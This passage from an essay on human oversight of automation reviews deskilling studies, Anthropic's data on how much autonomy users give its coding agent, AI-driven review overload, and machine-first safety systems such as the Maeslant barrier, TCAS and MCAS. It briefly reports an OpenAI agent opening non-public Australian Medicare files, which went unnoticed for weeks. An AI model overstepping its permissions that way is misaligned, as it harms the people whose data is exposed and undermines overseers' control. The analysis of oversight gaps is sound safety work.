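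AI help can also improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group with no help, though the two hint groups did not differ significantly. This result may look better than the Turkish one because people with no help are easier to outperform than people with a textbook.

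*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the problem of supervising AI. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. The tasks took at most 35 minutes, and half of the programmers could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested the skills needed to supervise AI-written code, which are finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts, but did not test writing code.

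The programmers with AI scored 17 per cent lower, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill they would most need to catch an AI's mistakes. On average they weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30 per cent of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

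Scores varied widely around the average. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the assistant. In three of them the programmers averaged between 65 and 86 per cent on the quiz, and in the other three between 24 and 39 per cent. The higher-scoring programmers asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it. The others handed over the coding, relied on the assistant more and more, or had it do the debugging. But the programmers chose their own way of working, and someone who asks why a program works may be a better learner with or without AI. The groups were also small, with about 26 people split among six. The researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which does little to encourage understanding.

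*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) leaves the same question open. Participants in the experiment solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. When asking for help cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse in the final solo round. The experimenters set the cost of asking, so it is reasonable to conclude that lowering it led to more requests. It is less certain that the requests caused the poorer results, because people who struggle with logic puzzles have more reason to ask.

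The experiments favour having the learner do the thinking while the machine supplies hints or explanations. The randomised evidence comes from comparing the two chatbots in Turkey. The programmers' habits are consistent with this, as are the contest records in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which separates AI that replaces practice from AI that adds to it. None of this shows that learning with AI is clearly better than learning without it. A company that wants its staff to be able to check a machine in five years may also have to let them do some of the work slowly.

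### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need information that doesn't come from the machine. Skitka's students could look at their own gauges, and Casner's pilots had a second altimeter on the other side of the cockpit. *Bias in the Loop* gave 2,784 people tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and asked them to decide whether an AI had copied the right values. A judge who receives a risk score from proprietary software has nothing comparable to check it against, and can only ask whether the score seems reasonable. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

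Supervisors also need time. An official who has to approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read the amount but rarely enough to find out that it is wrong. In some systems, nobody could have enough time. Bainbridge held that if a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Where people have to follow the computer's reasoning in detail, it must use methods and a pace they can follow, even if a faster method exists, so supervising the machine means giving up part of its advantage. In one experiment Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made results worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

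Operators need to practice the thinking as well as the routine. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She pointed out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience from real failures. Managers, however, are likely to see a system that has run for ten years without trouble as the best place to save on training.

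Finally, supervisors need the power to refuse what the machine proposes. Every participant in these experiments could refuse without penalty, and many still followed wrong instructions. Employees often have less power to refuse. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since an operator who knows he can take over feels differently about a boring and responsible job. The managers may have had good reasons to prevent this if the automatic controls ran the plant better. But operators who could take control only when nobody was looking would have had trouble doing so when they were right to take over.

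### What short experiments leave out

Skitka's students flew for just over an hour, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers had 35 minutes. Such experiments can show that people miss errors or learn less under particular conditions, but not whether the programmers would have caught up within a week of ordinary work or fallen further behind over a year. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between two kinds of evidence. Controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale. Records of how millions of people use AI show how they apply the abilities they already have, but not whether they are gaining new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

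A point of no return is even harder to capture in an experiment, because the researchers in all of the learning experiments could take the machine away. The pupils lost some marks when they sat their test without a chatbot, but nothing else depended on the chatbot, and their teachers still knew the mathematics. When an ambulance service withdraws its dispatch software, patients may die while the staff relearn the work, and there may be nobody left to teach them. Whether the service can recover depends on how long relearning takes and how many people can still teach, and none of these experiments measured either.

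An experiment that created a point of no return would be indefensible, because it would have to leave a hospital or an airline unable to work without its machines. Researchers could still measure some of what leads up to one. They could retrain pilots like those Casner studied and record how many hours each needs to regain their earlier standard, then repeat this with younger pilots who have had less practice flying by hand. If the hours rose from one generation to the next, an airline would know that returning to manual flying would take longer. It would need to find this out while it still employed instructors who had flown without the computers.

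## What happens where automation is in daily use

Experiments like those on pilots and pupils are short, and the researchers decide who gets the machine. Workplace studies can show what people do after months of using one, but users and non-users there usually differ in other ways too, so it is harder to tell what the machine caused.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their examinations prevent more cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

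*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared the three months before the AI software was introduced with the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

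The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but after they began using AI, they found adenomas less often when working without it. Their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and feel less responsible when it is off.

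Doctors using AI found adenomas less often than randomised trials would suggest. In a pooled analysis of 20 such trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. With the same gain here, and patients like the earlier ones, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 36 per cent of examinations with AI, but they found them in 25 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues warn that if using AI makes doctors worse at examinations without it, trials that compare examinations with and without AI will overstate how much it helps.

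The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If half of the later patients had come from a group with an adenoma detection rate of only 16 per cent, the average would have fallen from 28 to 22 per cent without any doctor getting worse. Adjusting for age and sex would not reveal this if the groups differed in why they had been referred, and the reason was missing from the records for 37 per cent of patients. The doctors were also busier, and nobody had recorded how long they spent looking for adenomas.

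Some other details point away from a large loss of skill. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which is what happens when an unusually good spell ends by chance. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before. The study had no comparison clinics without AI in the same months, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Replying to letters about their article, Budzyń and colleagues called the work hypothesis-generating. It still matters a lot in the debate because *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

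### When the tool goes away

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
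|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the more experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. If so, the doctors adapted within a few months at most. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Among the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning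 during the study, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing some skill need not be harmful. A doctor who no longer has to spot every growth may give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They think the loss becomes unsafe when clinics fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They want clinics to measure doctors' results with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. The separate measurements seem more urgent, since a clinic that only looks at results with AI can't tell how much unassisted practice its doctors need.

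Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns around the start of April 2023 and restored access four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky treated the ban as a natural experiment on programmers. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared the activity of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, just before and just after the ban began with that of users in Austria and France. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) adds Spain to the comparison and checks whether the Italians' working hours changed. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended.

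The longer period matters for measuring dependence. If output drops and then recovers while the ban is still in force, that suggests people adapted, whereas a recovery only after the tool comes back suggests they needed it. Two weeks of data can show the initial drop in output but can't reliably tell these cases apart. Even a quick recovery is ambiguous, because programmers may have gone back to their old methods, switched to another tool or got around the ban.

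The ban was also an easy test, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and the programmers who lost it had learned to work without it. A ban today would also affect people who have never held a programming job without an AI assistant. Outages could provide more recent tests, but most are short enough that a programmer can postpone the work until her assistant returns, so they give little evidence of whether she could do it alone.

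### How much freedom people give agents

The Polish clinics' software switched itself on and off, but programmers who use an AI agent choose how much to let it do on its own. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve each action, though they can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's records to show how this choice changes as users gain experience.

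People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Many experienced users had therefore moved from approving actions in advance to stopping the agent when they objected.

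Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise without giving it up, and argues that people don't have to approve every action so long as they can step in when it matters. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because users who approve each step can refuse at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt, while users who have stopped approving steps can refuse only by interrupting. The records don't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent), but 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

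A veto also works only while someone is watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive for only about half an hour.

The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day or more. Anyone who distrusted the agent and left early is not among them. Some of the rise from 20 to 40 per cent may therefore come from distrustful users leaving rather than from users changing their behaviour. Following the same users over time would help to separate the two effects.

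The pattern is similar at companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex ones. A complex task can take hundreds of steps, which makes it impractical for a person to approve each one. Anthropic also estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible and that most carried little risk.

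Anthropic is measuring its own product in all of this research. Claude rated the risk and autonomy, and privacy rules kept people from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more freedom than users give them, and its commercial interest in that conclusion doesn't make it false. Anthropic discloses many of the limits, including that it can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work later. It has also acknowledged that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address. It ran a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of its usage data, though they still depended on Anthropic for access.

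### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

People also delegate decisions in ordinary conversation, where no setting records it. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this too is a developer's study of its own product. The models rated each conversation for three risks: that it would leave the user with false beliefs, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over personal decisions or actions.

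In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude gave them the exact words, sometimes with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait. The users appeared to send the messages nearly unchanged, then come back for the next one. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

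Sharma and colleagues also rated how much people relied on the AI, from mild (checking with it out of habit) to severe (saying they couldn't get through the day without it). People who relied on it more were also more likely to have conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions.

The reported rates of actual harm may be too low. Sharma and colleagues counted a case as actual when the conversation contained signs of harm, such as an expression of regret, but people who regret a decision often don't return to tell the chatbot. The raters also saw one conversation at a time, so a woman who asks on Monday whether to leave her job, on Wednesday whether to leave her husband and on Friday whether to sell the house may look like three mild cases. On the other hand, a conversation can count as risky even if the user ignored the advice or the advice was good. Sharma and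 colleagues point out that any doctor has the same kind of influence over a patient.

Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. This is a concern because AI companies train their models partly on user feedback. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and on Dworkin's account a person can defer autonomously if she has thought about it and accepts it. But someone who is pleased with every answer has little reason to think about the arrangement, which Kuflik thought people must do from time to time.

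### More work than people can check

A company can lose control of its work even when every employee intends to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are accepted. Records from 802 developers show that the company did not reach the target until the tenth month.

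| Measure | At first | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Changes on which a person wrote a comment in review | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |

The percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the company had about 310 by April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew only by half. At the earlier rate, people reviewed 89 of the 100 changes and left 11, and at the later rate they reviewed about 211 of the 310 and left 99. People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold.

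Much of the extra human review was also cursory. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Aghion and Tirole's model of an overloaded manager would predict this. The reviewer kept her formal authority to refuse a change but used it less and less.

The evidence about causes is stronger for output than for review. He and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing how each developer's work changed after she started using AI with how it changed for coworkers whose use stayed the same. Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. The evidence on review is a single trend at one company, though such a large increase in work probably contributed to the shortage of reviewers. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues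 found that changes labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others. This suggests that reviewers ran short of time for all code, and didn't simply trust the AI's more.

Any harm is hard to see. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a fault, and He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company's own target, the number of completed changes, showed only success. The company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other companies may be moving more slowly.

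Public code shows a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI research and development projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for changes with such signs was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes made jointly by humans and AI were closed without explicit review. Among these, changes from people with little ownership of the code, whose work a project would normally want to check most carefully, got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

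### Finding out late

When nobody reviews an action beforehand or watches it happen, a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Australian Medicare files, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. For at least a month, the company could neither stop the agent from doing the same thing again nor warn anyone.

A delay in discovering errors does more harm when the machine works faster. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and oversteps its permissions once in every 10,000. If its owner checks the logs daily, she will usually find the first violation before there is a second. If she first checks after 45 days, she will find about nine. A clerk who took 50 actions a day and overstepped just as often per action would probably have committed no violations in that time.

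Delay also makes Anthropic's figure for irreversible actions less reassuring. Opening a file changes nothing in the system that holds it, so a rater could easily class it as harmless. But nobody can undo a disclosure, and the patients can't object to one they haven't heard about. A company that relies on vetoes and later checks needs to know how long its checks take to find a violation. It could measure this by planting harmless violations in its own agents' logs and timing how long its staff take to notice them.

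## Three safety systems that take precedence over human judgement

People have little time to correct a mistake when a storm surge is about to reach Rotterdam or two airliners are half a minute from colliding, so governments and engineers have sometimes given a machine precedence over the people on the spot. The Dutch government openly chose to let a computer close a storm barrier. Aviation authorities ruled that pilots must obey a collision warning even when a controller tells them otherwise. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that most pilots didn't know existed could push the aircraft's nose down.

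### Why a computer closes the Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier stands in the New Waterway, the canal that connects Rotterdam to the North Sea. Its two hollow gates, each 210 metres wide, normally rest in docks on the banks. To close the barrier, machinery floods the docks, pushes the floating gates into the channel and lets water into them until they sink to the bottom. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, it closes automatically when the forecast water level exceeds 3.00 metres near Rotterdam or 2.90 metres near Dordrecht. Both heights are measured from the Dutch reference level, which is about average sea level.

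A computer system called BOS, short for the Dutch for "decision and support system", decides whether to close the barrier. According to CGI, which built it, BOS uses weather readings to calculate the expected water levels every ten minutes. The city may flood if the barrier stays open in a severe storm, but closing it needlessly blocks a major port and costs millions of euros. River water also builds up behind the barrier if it stays closed too long.

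The design requirement was that the barrier should fail to close at most once in 1,000 attempts. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) reports that the builders therefore chose a completely automatic procedure, to avoid failures through human error. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues) reports that analysis during the design found that human decisions in critical situations undermined reliability. CGI claims that science has proven that a person fails once in every 1,000 decisions, and that the ministry therefore thought a computer safer.

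If that figure were right, human error alone would account for all the failures the barrier is allowed, leaving no margin for stuck valves or broken pumps. BOS had to meet a much stricter standard of wrongly leaving the barrier open at most once in 100,000 decisions. But CGI gives no reference for its figure, and a single error rate for all human decisions is implausible. The standard handbook on human error, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983, gives different rates for different tasks and adjusts them for stress.

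The case for the computer doesn't depend on the exact rate. People would be poorly placed to decide well, because they would face a real closure only once in several years, perhaps at night, knowing that it would stop the port. A second person might help little, since Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

### Software that no storm can test

Moor wanted a long and varied record before he would call a computer competent, and BOS can't have one. Rijkswaterstaat closes the barrier once a year as a test, and it closed for storms in November 2007, January 2018 and December 2023. Suppose it had closed 30 times without a failure. A barrier that fails once in ten attempts would have a 4 per cent chance of such a record, so the record would be strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But the chance would be 74 per cent for a barrier that fails once in 100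 attempts and 97 per cent for one that fails once in 1,000, so the record would be little help in distinguishing between those two rates. CGI estimated that it would take at least 2,000 years of tests to prove BOS reliable.

The builders therefore had to rely on inspecting the design, which Moor had thought unnecessary in principle. They used formal methods, which describe a program in mathematical notation so that people or other programs can check it for contradictions and missing cases. They used a notation called Z to describe the data in BOS and what each operation does, and another, Promela, to describe the order in which the parts of three critical subsystems act. A program called Spin then searched the Promela descriptions for errors, such as two parts waiting for each other forever.

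These checks left gaps. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) recounts that programmers wrote the code by hand, and that researchers who later compared one component with its Z description found discrepancies. That component determines whether the water will rise too high. The rules for when and how to close the barrier never had a formal description, so Goorden and colleagues had to work from ordinary text.

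BOS only gives the orders, and a separate system, BESW, operates the pumps, valves and dock doors. Beers and colleagues translated BESW's design document, which contains 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a formal model and checked 40 properties. Of these, 36 held immediately and one was fundamentally wrong. The modelling also showed that when pumps break down, the design allows more pumps to run than the electricity budget permits. Rijkswaterstaat treats the document as authoritative, but nobody had formally checked it before. The fault doesn't mean that the barrier would have stayed open in a storm, but a routine annual test may never reveal it, because it arises only after pumps break down.

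### The dispute over the failure rate

Soon after the builders delivered the barrier in 1997, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat claimed that it didn't meet the requirement. The agency decided in 2000 to repeat the analysis, and in 2003 the consultancy NRG estimated that the barrier would fail about once in ten attempts, a hundred times more often than the requirement allowed. Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the difference. The designers had made one estimate for all the software, while NRG estimated the risk of each software task, and even its lowest estimate was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a first-rate safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up.

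In February 2006 a television programme published letters in which the province of South Holland and a water board raised the alarm. In the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Green Left member Wijnand Duyvendak complained that the government had promised a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but that the real rate was 1 in 9. He asked whether Rijkswaterstaat had assumed a rate of 1 in 100 since about 2001 without telling the water board, the province or parliament. Boelhouwer, a Labour member, asked why the junior minister now said that people would have to solve the problem, when the government had chosen this system to rule out human failure.

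The ministry answered in a letter of 20 February, in which the junior minister promised to find out how a less reliable barrier would affect the dikes behind it. Bijl (2006) published the results for Rijkswaterstaat that October in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*. An outside review had judged a failure rate of 1 in 100 realistic and achievable. Bijl compared that rate, and rates half and twice as high, with the original requirement.

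| Chance of failing to close | Largest rise in the water level that dikes must withstand | Extra length of dike that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | Less than 10 cm | None |
| 1 in 100 | About 20 cm | 6 km |
| 1 in 50 | Almost 40 cm | Almost 13 km |

Bijl formally rated the barrier "insufficient". The damage to the dikes' safety margin looked limited, but Bijl could not assess 88 per cent of the sluices and other structures in the dikes for lack of reliable data. Rijkswaterstaat still adopted the weaker requirement of 1 in 100, because it thought the original could not be met and that only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike would need raising.

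The government could also have set the barrier to close at a lower water level. Slootjes (2006) studied lowering Rotterdam's threshold from 3.00 to 2.80 metres to compensate for the higher failure rate, but Rijkswaterstaat still gives it as 3.00 metres. People still set the threshold, weighing the port's income against the risk of a flood, which is consistent with Moor's rule that computers should not rank people's basic values.

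Computable, a Dutch IT publication, reported that two outside computer scientists, Chris Verhoef and Jan Friso Groote, also questioned whether the barrier would close when needed. They argued from international benchmarks that software projects of this size contain more errors than they should. Such benchmarks can't show whether this particular program is worse than its builders believed, but they are a reason not to take the builders' word for it. Groote later helped build the formal model that exposed the pump fault.

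The dispute was as much about the mandate as about the software. The government had justified the barrier by promising a particular reliability. In 2003 Rijkswaterstaat had an estimate a hundred times worse, but members of parliament were still asking for the basic facts three years later. People entitled to authorise a machine also need to be told when it no longer meets the terms of that authorisation.

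### Who watches the barrier

To meet the weaker requirement, Rijkswaterstaat began to plan maintenance according to risk and formally provided for staff to repair hardware and software failures during a closure. As Boelhouwer had noticed, this gave people a role again, though mainly in repairing the system. Freeing a stuck valve can rescue a closure that has already gone wrong, whereas requiring a person to approve every closure adds a new way for it to fail.

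The water magazine H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) describes the barrier's first storm closure, on 8 November 2007. BOS calls in the operational team at 2.60 metres, below the level at which it closes the gates. That night nearly 20 specialists worked in three teams, one for the water, one for the machinery and one for decisions. BOS closed the barrier while the technicians followed each step on their monitors, ready to switch to manual control. This is the degree of delegation at which the machine acts unless someone vetoes it. Rijkswaterstaat says a team is still present whenever it expects flooding.

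The checks on the whole system are less reassuring than those on a single closure. Mooyaart reports that managers still struggle to meet even the 1-in-100 requirement, and Rijkswaterstaat's own reliability experts say its assessment misses important ways the system could fail. The risk model contains more than 1,200 pages of fault trees, diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones, and it doesn't match the report on it. This matters because failure to close accounts for more than 70 per cent of the estimated frequency of flooding in Rotterdam. Mooyaart also calculates that about 25 centimetres of sea level rise could make it worthwhile to require ten times the reliability.

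Goorden and colleagues report that Rijkswaterstaat's industrial partners no longer know enough Z and Promela to fully understand the original specifications. The researchers also doubt that a software company could reuse the specifications in a new system. They tried another method on part of the decision rules, in which engineers describe the machinery and the requirements and a tool generates the controller.

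The old text was a poor basis for this work because it listed the steps without the reasons for them. BOS sends the harbour control centre a message before it raises the water in the docks. The team first assumed that BOS had to wait for confirmation, but barrier experts said that if no answer comes in time, it should issue a warning and continue. A company without access to those experts might have built a barrier that waits for a reply even when the telephone lines are down.

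The new method doesn't remove the shortage, since engineers in industry tend not to know it either. Goorden and colleagues therefore documented each part of their model in plain language, mathematics and code, so that barrier experts who can't read the formulas can still check it. Replacing the software also takes a long time. In 2007, H2O reported that the control system would need replacing between 2012 and 2015. The ministry later restarted a delayed replacement project, aiming to finish before the winter of 2021–22, but in 2025 Beers and colleagues still described the barrier's control software as due for replacement.

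The Dutch could take the decision back from BOS fairly easily, as long as the teams know how to run a closure by hand. Doing without the barrier would be much harder. The original plan for this coast had been to raise the dikes along the waterway, which is difficult where homes and businesses stand close to them. Rotterdam therefore depends more on the gates than on the computer that closes them, but that could change if the people who understand the closing procedure retire before anyone writes down the reasons for it.

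### TCAS and the collision over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in airliners tracks nearby aircraft by querying their transponders. If a collision seems likely, usually within about half a minute, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. Pilots normally carry out the instruction by hand. The US Congress required TCAS on large airliners after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California.

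On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The controller, who couldn't see these instructions, repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, the 757's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

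The controller had not told the 757 to change height, so following him would have meant staying level. Ignoring differences in timing, the two crews' choices could have combined in four ways.

| Tupolev's crew follows | 757's crew follows | What the aircraft do |
|---|---|---|
| The controller | The controller | The Tupolev descends and the 757 stays level |
| TCAS | TCAS | The Tupolev climbs and the 757 descends |
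| TCAS | The controller | The Tupolev climbs and the 757 stays level |
| The controller | TCAS | Both descend |

The aircraft are brought together only when one crew follows the controller and the other follows TCAS. If both crews had followed the controller, they would probably have survived, so the accident shows that pilots need to know in advance whose instruction to follow, not that the machine's instructions were better than his. Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev had descended against the TCAS instruction. They also criticised the international rules and the manuals as incomplete and partly contradictory. One passage in the Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets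 had narrowly missed each other over Japan after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

There are good reasons to put TCAS first. It instructs both crews within seconds, and the two devices coordinate their instructions. A controller may be busy elsewhere, as the one in Zurich was, and has to speak to the crews one after the other. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under the new procedures, controllers must not interfere until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Stall and ground-proximity warnings still take precedence over TCAS.

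The rule resembles the emergency override that Kuflik wanted, because pilots keep the controls but may refuse only for a serious reason. Engineers also improved the software, so it reverses its instructions more reliably when one crew isn't complying. Even when TCAS is probably wrong, a crew deciding whether to disobey it has to consider that the other crew is relying on them to obey. This reliance makes the rule hard for any one country to abandon, since its pilots would follow controllers while the pilots they met followed TCAS.

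### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the aircraft flies with its nose high, the engines tend to push the nose higher. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like the older 737, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the new model without simulator training.

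In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, when both the angle of the wing to the oncoming air and the force on the aircraft were unusually high, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the condition about force and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS then relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Each time the pilots moved the tail back, MCAS could act again five seconds later if that sensor still showed too steep an angle. The tail can tilt just under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it to about its limit.

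Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know that Boeing had extended MCAS to work at low speeds. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as a familiar fault and respond within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

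On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. Pilots could therefore override MCAS, but they had to work out how while several alarms sounded, without knowing that the system existed. Practice in flying by hand could not have taught them about it, and the manual left it out.

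After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to cut the power in such a case. The FAA estimated in December 2018 that without a change to the aircraft there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, yet it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. The power came back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

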